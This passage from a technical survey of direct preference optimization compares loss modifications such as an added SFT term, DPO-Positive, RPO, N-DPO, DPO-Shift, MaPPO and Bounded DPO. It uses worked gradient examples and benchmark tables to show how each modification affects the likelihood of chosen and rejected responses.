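| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench score | 5.49 | 5.79 |

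The benefit depends on choosing $\rho$ well. Luo and colleagues tried four values on Pythia-2.8B and measured win rates against both the chosen responses and the SFT model. Only $\rho = 0.0001$, the value used for the Pythia results above, beat DPO on both measures for either dataset. At 0.001, the win rate against TL;DR's chosen summaries fell to 29.9%, well below DPO's. Adding SAM to two related losses, SLiC-HF and CPO, also raised every score, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance.

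They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. DPO lowered the number of refusals on 65 test requests from 47 (72.3%) to 46 (70.8%), and DPO with SAM raised it to 49 (75.4%), so the differences are tiny. DPO also did far less damage here than in the original experiment, so SAM had little to correct. Combining SAM with CHES filtering gave a more convincing result, with 57 refusals compared with 51 for filtering alone. But these pairs were on-policy too, so SAM may help for reasons other than squeezing.

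## Adding a likelihood term to hold the chosen response up

Reducing the downward push on unlikely rejected responses helps keep the chosen response likely, but only indirectly. A more direct method is to add a loss term that raises the chosen response's likelihood. This term is usually the ordinary SFT loss, which needs no extra data and almost no extra code. However, it brings back the main risk of SFT, that the model learns to copy its examples.

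### What the SFT term does to an update

With a coefficient $\alpha$, the loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

With the SFT term added, each step pushes the chosen log-probability up with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$ and the rejected one down with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. In plain DPO the two strengths are always equal, so changing $\beta$ doesn't alter the update's direction. The extra $\alpha$ tilts the update towards the chosen response.

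How much extra push the chosen response needs depends on the pair's gradients. In the worked example of gradient entanglement, the chosen response became more likely only if its push was more than 1.2 times as strong as the rejected one's. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's push on each response starts at 0.05, so any $\alpha$ above 0.01 is enough at first. DPO's push weakens as the margin grows, but $\alpha$ stays the same, so the ratio of the chosen push to the rejected push rises. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the ratio reaches 1.8 at a margin of 20 and 3.3 at a margin of 31. Beyond that point, the rejected response would also become more likely if the gradients were still the same as at the start.

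The SFT term therefore tends to dominate late in training. *Rethinking DPO* argues that with the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ it dominates from the first step, because its push on the chosen response is at least ten times as strong as DPO's. This is true if the term uses the log-probability of the whole response, but several implementations divide it by the response's length. For a response of 100 tokens, $\alpha = 1$ then adds only 0.01 to the push, a fifth of DPO's initial strength, and exceeds DPO's push only once the margin passes 22. For a response of 500 tokens it adds 0.002, so the length-normalised version gives long responses less protection. Coefficients from different papers are therefore comparable only if one knows which version each paper used.

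### Iterative RPO on reasoning problems

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the length-normalised version to improve the reasoning of Llama-2-70B-Chat:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. The method, Iterative RPO, first has the model write many solutions to each training problem. For GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 grade-school word problems, it wrote 30 per problem. Solutions with the right final answer could serve as chosen responses, and those with a wrong answer as rejected ones. The researchers added the dataset's human-written solution to the chosen set so that every problem had a correct one. They drew ten pairs per problem, trained the model on them, and had the new model write the solutions for the next round.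 They tried $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose 1.

The table shows accuracy after one round on GSM8K, on the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
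| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Adding the likelihood term raised GSM8K accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1% with the same preference pairs. The combined loss gained 17.5 points on GSM8K, 7.0 on ARC and 5.2 on MATH, about the sum of the gains from SFT alone and DPO alone (15.8, 7.0 and 4.2). Running SFT first and then DPO gave much smaller gains, so the term has to be applied during preference training. On MATH, SFT alone gave nearly all of the improvement.

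Pang and colleagues also tracked log-probabilities. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO, especially when training started from a model that had already been through SFT on them. With the SFT term, the chosen solutions became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The margin between them grew in every run. These results are consistent with displacement having limited DPO's performance. On ARC and MATH, however, the chosen solutions became slightly more likely even under plain DPO, and its accuracy on MATH still did not improve. Displacement can't explain that result, and the SFT term may have helped independently of displacement by training the model further on correct solutions.

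The second, third and fourth rounds raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%, so most of the second round's gain came from updating the model and sampling again. A program can check the answers to all of these tasks, and nearly all the solutions came from the model itself. Pang and colleagues caution that the likelihood term's value is unclear when the pairs come from other models.

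### A penalty that switches off at the reference

An SFT term keeps raising the chosen response's probability even if it has never fallen. Pal and colleagues proposed a one-sided alternative called DPO-Positive. In the notation used here, the formula that *Rethinking DPO* gives for it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[m - \lambda \max(0,\, -\rho(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

The penalty is zero, and the loss is the same as DPO's, as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, each log unit the chosen response loses reduces the margin by a further $\lambda$. In the first worked example, both log-probabilities fall, the chosen response's to −120 and the rejected one's to −150. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty lowers the margin from 30 to −70, and the loss rises from 0.049 to 7.0. The gradient on the chosen response's log-probability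 also becomes six times the size of the gradient on the rejected one's.

The penalty stops at the reference level, so it doesn't further encourage memorising the chosen text. But a large enough drop in the rejected response's log-probability can offset the penalty. If it falls to −250 in this example, the loss returns to 0.049 with the chosen response still at −120. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the loss is still lowest when the rejected response has a probability of zero and the chosen one has any probability above zero.

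*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also uses the abbreviation DPOP, but for a different method. That method penalises the text the reference model generates when it always picks the most likely next token.

### The SFT term as a defence against a wrong reward

Liu and colleagues give the SFT term a theoretical justification. A reward model fitted to a finite dataset can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in the data, and training a language model to maximise that reward favours the responses it overrates. Their answer is to choose the model that performs best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels reasonably well:

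$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{r}\; \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}$$

The response $y$ comes from the model $\pi$, and $y_0$ comes from a baseline distribution. The last term, $\mathcal{L}(r)$, is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward function on the labels. The inner minimisation lowers the reward of the model's responses relative to the baseline, and only $\mathcal{L}(r)$ limits how far. If the data contain nothing similar to a response, its reward can fall far without increasing $\mathcal{L}(r)$, so the best model avoids such responses.

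This looks impractical to compute, but it reduces to a simple loss. First, the maximum and minimum can change places if the set of reward functions is compact and meets a convexity condition. For a fixed reward function, the best model is then the one from the DPO derivation, and the maximised part equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. That leaves

$$\min_{r}\; \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y_0)\big] + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}$$

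If we write the reward in terms of the model, as DPO does, $Z(x)$ cancels and the bracket becomes $-\beta \log \pi(y_0 \mid x)$ plus a constant. The whole expression is then the DPO loss plus an SFT term of weight $\eta\beta$ on the baseline responses. If these are the dataset's chosen responses, this is the loss at the start of this section with $\alpha = \eta\beta$. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). The R in Iterative RPO stands for "Reasoning" instead.

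The accompanying theorem compares the trained model with any other model whose responses the dataset covers. With high probability, the trained model's expected true reward is lower by at most an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. Coverage here means that any reward function that is nearly right about the pairs in the data is also nearly right when it compares the other model's responses with the baseline. This condition is much weaker than full coverage because the dataset doesn't need to cover bad responses. But the theorem gives no guarantee relative to a model whose good answers are unlike anything in the data.

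The bound is also very loose. It contains the factor $(1 + e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R = 5$ and 60,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback, the bound is above 100 even when the coverage coefficient is 1, although two models' average rewards can't differ by more than 5. The theorem gives a reason to expect the term to help, but no usable estimate of how much. It does imply that $\eta$ should shrink as the dataset grows, halving when the number of pairs quadruples.

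Liu and colleagues tested the method using the published training set-ups of two chat models, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters. They trained with and without the SFT term, and GPT-4 judged the resulting models' answers.

| Test | Zephyr-beta, DPO | Zephyr-beta, RPO | Zephyr-Gemma, DPO | Zephyr-Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
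| MT-Bench score | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
| Win rate against the other method | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |

Every comparison favours the SFT term, but the differences are small. The last row uses 150 prompts per model, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points. The chosen responses also stayed clearly more likely with the term than under DPO. Liu and colleagues report using $\eta = 0.005$, which by their formula makes the term's initial push only 1% as strong as DPO's. That seems too weak for a visible effect, so 0.005 may be the whole coefficient rather than $\eta$. In a later experiment with a length-normalised term and a coefficient of 0.2, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.3% to 49.9%, while scores on ARC-Challenge and a standard test of Python programming hardly changed. Mathematics was one of the tasks that gained most, as in Pang and colleagues' work.

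### Measurements across coefficients

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative sweep. The researchers wanted to stop Qwen3-8B from siding too readily with users who ask for advice about personal conflicts. For each request, a frozen copy of the model listed other people with a stake in the matter and judged whether each would accept a given answer. An answer that everyone would accept became the chosen response, and one that somebody would not accept became the rejected response. The researchers then trained the model with the Iterative RPO loss, aiming for it to endorse users' actions about as often as human advisers do.

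| α | Endorses the user | Answers as a character in the user's story |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |
| Human advisers | 52.7% | – |

DPO alone left the model far from the human rate, and $\alpha = 0.5$ brought it close. At higher values, the model answered as if it were somebody in the user's story, for instance by describing how its own feelings had been hurt. The researchers suspect that the loss caused this. That is plausible, because they produced some of the candidate answers by asking the model to respond from another person's point of view, and an SFT term trains the model on everything in a chosen answer, including its voice.

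They chose a coefficient of 0.5 and kept it for other datasets. It led to this confusion in 26.7% of answers to users who said they intended to cause harm, compared with 3.4% of answers to general advice questions. An extra round of preference training, which rewarded answers in an assistant's voice, cut these rates to 4.9% and 0.6%. A coefficient that is safe on one dataset can therefore cause much unwanted copying on another.

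The SFT term did not help with all of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' data. For one baseline, they made pairs from answers sampled from Qwen3-8B and preferred those that took the same side as a human adviser. They tried $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6, but plain DPO worked best, possibly because the model was already likely to give these chosen answers. The main method's chosen answers often came from special prompts, so they may have needed the SFT term to raise their likelihood directly.

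In general chat, the best coefficient can be much smaller. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five values from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. It stopped at 0.5 because the SFT term was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. That DPO loss is 0.693, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too low as a total for a whole response. If the loss was averaged per token, the best coefficient is about a thirtieth of the one Pang and colleagues chose for mathematics. One possible reason is that a correct solution is worth copying, while the preferred answer to an open-ended request may only be the better of two mediocre ones.

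Two other papers report sweeps without such a clear optimum. *StalePO* (2026), on machine translation, tested a related anchoring term that preserves the model's original behaviour. Without the term, results stayed close to the untrained model's. A strength of 0.5 improved them greatly, and strengths of 1 and 2 added little more. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that the effect of an SFT term depended on the task. The term made training steadier but could cause overfitting on simple examples.

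### Preserving the total probability of the pair

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* supports neither response on its own and tries to keep their combined probability constant. C2-DPO has a version with the same aim, but whole-response probabilities are tiny and depend heavily on length. The newer method replaces each one with $\bar\pi(y) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and adds the penalty

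$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)^2$$

The penalty grows whether the total of the two responses' length-normalised probabilities rises or falls, so the model can't reduce it by memorising both responses. If two 100-token responses each start with a log-probability of −100 and fall to −120 and −150, the total drops from 0.74 to 0.52. The method, N-DPO, also divides the log-ratios in the DPO loss by length.

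For three models trained on UltraFeedback, the table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and, in brackets, the average change in score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
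| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

N-DPO had the highest win rate of these methods on all three models. On Llama, its relative gain over DPO was 15%, although the paper's abstract gives more than 20%. DPO-Positive slightly improved scores on the other tests but left two of the win rates at their starting levels, so it may have prevented damage mainly by keeping the model close to the reference model.

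Most of N-DPO's advantage may come from dividing by length. In a separate comparison, removing the penalty but keeping the length normalisation lowered the win rate only from 22.1% to 20.2% on Mistral, from 29.4% to 28.5% on Llama and from 8.0% to 7.3% on OLMo. Consistent with this, a calculation using the Llama settings and the joint fall above shows that the penalty pushes on the chosen response about 1% as strongly as the preference loss does.

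The paper also found that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the fall in likelihood. When Llama was trained with DPO, the likelihood of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 log units, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically fell by about 10. On Mistral, the 4.9% of tokens that lost more than 2 log units account for about 68% of the net fall, and on OLMo 1.8% of tokens account for about the same share. This helps to explain how a model's answers can improve while the responses it trained on become less likely, since most of the wording is barely affected. Full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" were the most frequent tokens among those that fell sharply, so part of the fall may reflect changes in formatting or sentence structure.

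Low-probability tokens have large gradients, so the penalty acts mainly on these outliers. On Llama it made the extreme drops much smaller. On Mistral, however, the outliers fell further under N-DPO than under DPO, by an average of 6.0 log units compared with 4.1, and by 40.3 compared with 22.6 in the worst case. The N-DPO run used three times the learning rate, which may explain the larger drops, but the penalty was evidently too weak to compensate.

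### When preference tuning becomes imitation

Adding the SFT term gave the worst results in that comparison. On Llama it reduced the win rate to 4.1%, far below the untrained model's. It also made the trained model's reward less accurate at ranking held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On Llama, DPO ranked 74.7% of the pairs correctly, while DPO with the SFT term ranked 37.7% correctly, which is worse than guessing. In most pairs, training with the SFT term had made the rejected response gain more log-probability per token than the chosen one.

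These figures probably exaggerate the danger. On AlpacaEval 1, an older and easier test, the paper reports a win rate of 76.4% in one table and 93.5% in another for the same method and model, so the outcome must have depended heavily on the settings. The paper doesn't list the SFT coefficients tested. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, and many of its chosen answers are probably worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own, which would make copying them harmful at any coefficient.

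Still, one would expect too much SFT to cause a failure in this direction. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on correct solutions alone, incorrect solutions to the same problems also became more likely, almost as likely as the correct ones. Both kinds came from the same model and shared much of their style and reasoning. Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions separated correct from incorrect slightly better, but barely raised the probability of the model's own correct solutions. Only the preference loss distinguishes a right answer from a similar wrong one, and a large SFT term outweighs it.

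A small coefficient delays this but doesn't remove the cause. If a prompt has one chosen answer, the combined loss is lowest when the model always gives that answer, as in the three-response example. For a real prompt, this means reciting the answer word for word, and the DPO loss doesn't penalise that. *Rethinking DPO* plotted the combined loss for a single pair and found that $\alpha$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's weakness in place, a value of 1 gave the intended behaviour, and a value of 10 drove the model far from its reference.

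Some memorisation occurs even without the likelihood term, as in the Gemma models trained with IPO. The term trains the model directly on the chosen text, which should increase memorisation. Pang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, win rates and log-probabilities, which don't show how much of the chosen text their models could recite.

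## Reweighting the chosen and rejected sides of the loss

An SFT term tilts each update towards the chosen response by adding to its push. Weakening the push on the rejected response has much the same effect. Suppose the chosen response gets a push of strength $d$ and the rejected one only a fraction $f$ of that. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ as the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the update is

$$d\,s_w - f d\,s_l = f d\,(s_w - s_l) + (1-f)\,d\,s_w$$

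This is a weaker DPO update plus an SFT update on the chosen response. Unlike the coefficient of an ordinary SFT term, $d$ shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair, so the SFT update weakens too.

### How hard each objective pushes

Chen and colleagues derive the chosen and rejected incentives, $d_w$ and $d_l$, for many objectives. The table lists the incentives for six of these objectives, where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the two log-ratios and $m$ is the margin.

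| Objective | Chosen incentive | Rejected incentive | Ratio of chosen to rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | Always 1 |
| IPO | $1/\beta - 2m$ | $1/\beta - 2m$ | Always 1 |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\,\sigma(\gamma - \bar m)$ | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\,\sigma(\gamma - \bar m)$ | Rejected length over chosen length |
| CPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m') + \lambda$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m')$ | Above 1, and grows with the margin |
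| KTO | $\lambda_w\,\sigma'(\rho_w)$ | $\lambda_l\,\sigma'(\rho_l)$ | Free to vary |
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-\rho_w)$ | $\sigma(\rho_l)$ | Free to vary |

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, and $\bar m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between these averages. The constant $\gamma$ is a target for that gap. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) is DPO without the reference model and with an SFT term of weight $\lambda$, so $m'$ is the plain difference between the two log-probabilities. DIL-BCE comes from a family of losses based on imitation learning. It treats each response as a separate yes-or-no classification problem:

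$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIL-BCE}} = \log(1+e^{-\rho_w}) + \log(1+e^{\rho_l})$$

In DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, the incentives to raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one both depend on a single margin, whereas in KTO and DIL-BCE each incentive depends only on its own response. In DIL-BCE, the ratio of the chosen incentive to the rejected one starts at 1, as in DPO. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 2 while the chosen response's stays the same, the rejected incentive drops from 0.5 to 0.12 and the ratio rises to 4.2. The chosen response may therefore lose some probability early in training and regain it later.

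Separate incentives do not guarantee this recovery. KTO's push on a response follows $\sigma'$, the slope of the logistic function, so it is strongest near the reference level and fades in both directions. A chosen response that has fallen a long way is therefore pushed up only weakly. In DIL-LSIF, another member of the DIL family, the chosen incentive is $e^{\rho_w}$, so less than 1% of the original push remains after a fall of 5 log units. Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) instead pushes the chosen response up with a constant strength of 1, however likely it has become. Its rejected incentive, $e^{\rho_l}/(2-e^{\rho_l})$, also starts at 1. It grows without limit as the rejected response approaches twice its reference probability and vanishes as that response becomes unlikely.

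SimPO's ratio varies from pair to pair but stays fixed during training. It is 2.1 for the two hair-braiding tutorials of 268 and 564 tokens, which favours the chosen response, and 0.03 for the 508-token crab bisque recipe and its 16-token alternative. AlphaPO, a 2025 variant of SimPO, replaces the logarithm in SimPO's reward with a function whose shape depends on a parameter $\alpha$, so the push on a response depends on its probability as well as its length.

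### Which ratios keep the chosen response up

The gradient-flow equations show what ratio a pair needs. Let $r$ be the ratio $d_w/d_l$ and $c$ the cosine between the two gradients. Setting each rate of change to zero gives the limits of what Chen and colleagues call the disentanglement band:

$$c\,\frac{|s_l|}{|s_w|} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{|s_l|}{|s_w|}$$

When the ratio is below the lower limit, lowering the rejected response's probability reduces the chosen response's probability by more than the direct push raises it, so both fall. Above the upper limit, raising the chosen response's probability also raises the rejected one's. Between the limits, the chosen response's probability stays the same or rises, and the rejected one's stays the same or falls. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive ratio gives this last result.

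In the earlier example, the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, so the band runs from 1.2 to 3.33 and DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. With incentives of 2 and 1, the chosen log-probability changes at a rate of $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$ and the rejected one at $2.4 - 4 = -1.6$.

The upper limit is $1/c^2$ times the lower one. This is a factor of 2.8 at a cosine of 0.6 but only 1.1 at 0.95, which leaves little room for error. The midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale is the ratio of the gradient lengths, $|s_l|/|s_w|$. If gradient length were proportional to response length, SimPO's weighting would fall exactly at this midpoint. If gradient length grew more slowly, as it would if the gradients of individual tokens partly cancelled, SimPO would overcorrect for differences in response length.

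Like the conditions for DPO, the band covers one pair at a time, and it moves as training changes the gradients.

### A fixed discount on the rejected side

*3D-Properties* proposed one of the simplest corrections, which is to give each side its own $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Flex-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta^{+}\rho_w - \beta^{-}\rho_l\big)$$

The paper motivates it with a toy model, a small neural network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the training pairs. Each of the first eight starts at a probability of 0.12. Under DPO, the chosen responses at first became more likely, while the probabilities of the rejected ones fell sharply. Later the chosen responses also became less likely, and the lost probability went to the two unseen responses.

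The paper's explanation starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to each probability. The rejected derivative is larger than the chosen one by a factor of $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$. This factor is 100 if the chosen response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, and it goes to infinity as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. However, the two derivatives are not on comparable scales, because a change of 0.001 is a third of the rejected response's probability but only 0.3% of the chosen one's. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are equal in size, and both shrink to zero. An appendix to the paper likewise reports that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size on both sides. The late decline in the toy model more likely comes from the parameters that all the responses share.

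The paper describes the weights as adaptive, but they stayed constant during each run. With $\beta^{+}$ at 0.1, the quality of Chinese poems written by a Baichuan2 model peaked when $\beta^{-}$ was about 0.08 and declined at lower values. The paper suggests this decline occurs because a very small $\beta^{-}$ turns preference tuning into SFT on the chosen responses.

For mathematics, the researchers trained Baichuan2-33B on pairs it had generated itself. On a test of 2,000 questions, GPT-4 gave full marks to 30.1% of the model's answers after Flex-DPO and 29.9% after DPO. On another test, of 1,072 questions, the figures were 81.2% and 80.2%. The standard errors are about 1.0 percentage points on the first test and 1.2 on the second, so neither difference is meaningful. The same experiments showed a clearer sign of overfitting under DPO. In the second epoch, the model ranked every training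 pair correctly and its loss was close to zero, while accuracy on held-out pairs from a general preference dataset improved far more slowly than in the first epoch.

DPO-Shift, by Yang and colleagues, uses the same loss in a different notation, with a factor $f$ in place of $\beta^{-}/\beta^{+}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_w - f\rho_l]\big)$$

The ratio of the incentives is $1/f$ throughout training. In the worked example, the two responses therefore move in opposite directions only if $f$ is between 0.3 and 0.83.

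The discount has a drawback, which the researchers quantify for a single training step. Relative to DPO, the chosen log-probability gains an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,(s_w \cdot s_l)$, and the margin changes by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,(s_w \cdot s_l - |s_l|^2)$. With $f = 0.5$ in the worked example, the chosen log-probability rises at a rate of 0.4 instead of falling at 0.2, but the margin grows at 1.2 instead of 2.6.

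To see how often this trade-off applies, they computed both quantities on UltraFeedback's test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. The discount would help the chosen response in 71.4% of the pairs and reduce the margin in 81.7%. For the other pairs, a factor above 1 might be better. They suggest setting $f$ separately for each pair but did not try it.

When they tried $f = 1.05$ for the whole dataset, the model soon produced unreadable text. Such a small change can be so destructive because, if both log-ratios fall by the same amount $k$, the expression in square brackets rises by $0.05k$, so the model can reduce its loss without learning to tell the responses apart. With $f$ even slightly below 1, the same fall raises the loss, whereas in standard DPO it leaves the loss unchanged.

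Slight discounts had large effects. With $f = 0.95$, Llama 3-8B had a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out chosen responses, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so that probability was 0.22 instead of 0.05. An effect this large makes sense if many pairs have closely aligned gradients of similar length, because the lower limit of their band is then close to 1 and a small increase in the ratio crosses it.

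Lower perplexity on chosen responses isn't independent evidence of better answers, because the discount is designed to raise the likelihood of those responses. The MT-Bench scores, judged by GPT-4o, are more informative.

| Factor on the rejected side | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
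| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Heavy discounts clearly made the model worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the chosen answers, because the model also became worse at ranking held-out pairs as $f$ decreased. The evidence that light discounts help is weaker. Of the 16 settings they tried, seven beat DPO on Llama, three beat it on Qwen, and only two beat it on both. Picking the best of 16 noisy scores would produce some apparent gains even if the discount had no effect.

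In a separate comparison with DPO, DPO-Shift won consistently when $f$ was close to 1. However, the judging was based partly on closeness to the dataset's reference answer, which favours any method that makes the chosen responses more likely.

A smaller weight on the rejected side changes the balance between the two responses, but it can also strengthen the push on the rejected response late in training. When the log-ratios are −20 and −50, DPO has nearly stopped, with both incentives at 0.005. With $f = 0.5$ the loss is still far from its minimum, so the incentives are 0.038 for the chosen response and 0.019 for the rejected one. Damping easy negatives had a similar side effect.

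### A discount taken from a reward model

A fixed factor treats a near tie in the same way as a pair with one good and one terrible answer. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, replace it with the reward gap $\Delta_r$, the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_w - \Delta_r\,\rho_l]\big)$$

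The scores are scaled so that the gap lies between 0 and 1. A gap of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a gap of 0 removes the rejected response from the loss. The name refers to maximum a posteriori estimation, which multiplies the likelihood of the data by a prior probability. The prior used here makes the product simplify to the loss above, but the researchers note that other forms would also be acceptable. The derivation therefore motivates the method without showing that the reward gap is the right weight.

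In one of their examples, the question is how long a printer needs to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both responses reach the correct answer of 12 minutes in slightly different words, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91, but DPO still pushes them far apart.

| Log-probability | Before preference tuning | After DPO | After MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −14.3 | −121.5 | −10.4 |
| Rejected response | −43.4 | −443.2 | −321.1 |
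| Difference | 29.1 | 321.7 | 310.7 |

MaPPO kept the chosen solution likely, but the log-probability of the rejected solution, which was equally correct, still fell by 278. The reward gap between the two was 0.04, so the loss pushed the chosen response up 25 times as strongly as it pushed the rejected one down. Such a weak downward push is unlikely to have caused the fall. Training on other pairs is a more plausible cause, and a weight on each pair can't prevent that effect.

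When both answers are good, a ratio of 25 is reasonable, since it will usually raise the probability of both. But the reward gap doesn't measure absolute quality, so two bad answers with rewards of 0.05 and 0.01 get the same weight, and the model learns to imitate the slightly less bad one. A minimum reward for the chosen response would be a natural safeguard.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, MaPPO had a win rate of 30.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2% for DPO, and 18.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 14.2% for DPO. These are some of the largest gains reported for any change to the loss weights. Lan and colleagues emphasise that MaPPO adds no hyperparameters to tune, but it needs numerical scores from a reward model. Part of the improvement may come from those scores, because they indicate how much better one answer is than the other, which the DPO loss does not take into account.

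### Limiting what suppression can achieve

Under a fixed discount, a large enough fall in the rejected response can still make up for a fall in the chosen one. With $f = 0.5$, log-ratios of −20 and −100 give the same loss as a DPO margin of 30. Bounded DPO (BDPO), which *Rethinking DPO* proposes, puts a ceiling on this compensation. In place of the rejected response's probability under the trained model, it uses a mixture with the reference model:

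$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

The mixture can't fall below $1-\lambda$ times the reference probability. In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_w - \log(\lambda e^{\rho_l} + 1 - \lambda)\big]\Big)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the paper's recommended value, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the expression in square brackets. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the chosen response's probability doesn't change, the loss can only fall from 0.693 to 0.659. To reduce the loss substantially, the model has to make the chosen response more likely.

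The table compares the losses for four ways of reaching a margin of 30 at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Outcome | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | DPO | DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | BDPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall | −20 | −50 | 0.049 | 0.127 | 2.07 |
| Both rise | 40 | 10 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| Chosen holds, rejected falls | 0 | −30 | 0.049 | 0.087 | 0.659 |
| Equal and opposite changes | 15 | −15 | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.189 |

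BDPO prevents the joint fall much more firmly than a discount does. But its loss barely improves when the chosen response's probability stays level and the rejected one's falls, and the joint rise has the lowest loss in the table. That could be a serious drawback when training a model to refuse unsafe requests, where much of the point is to make the rejected answer less likely.

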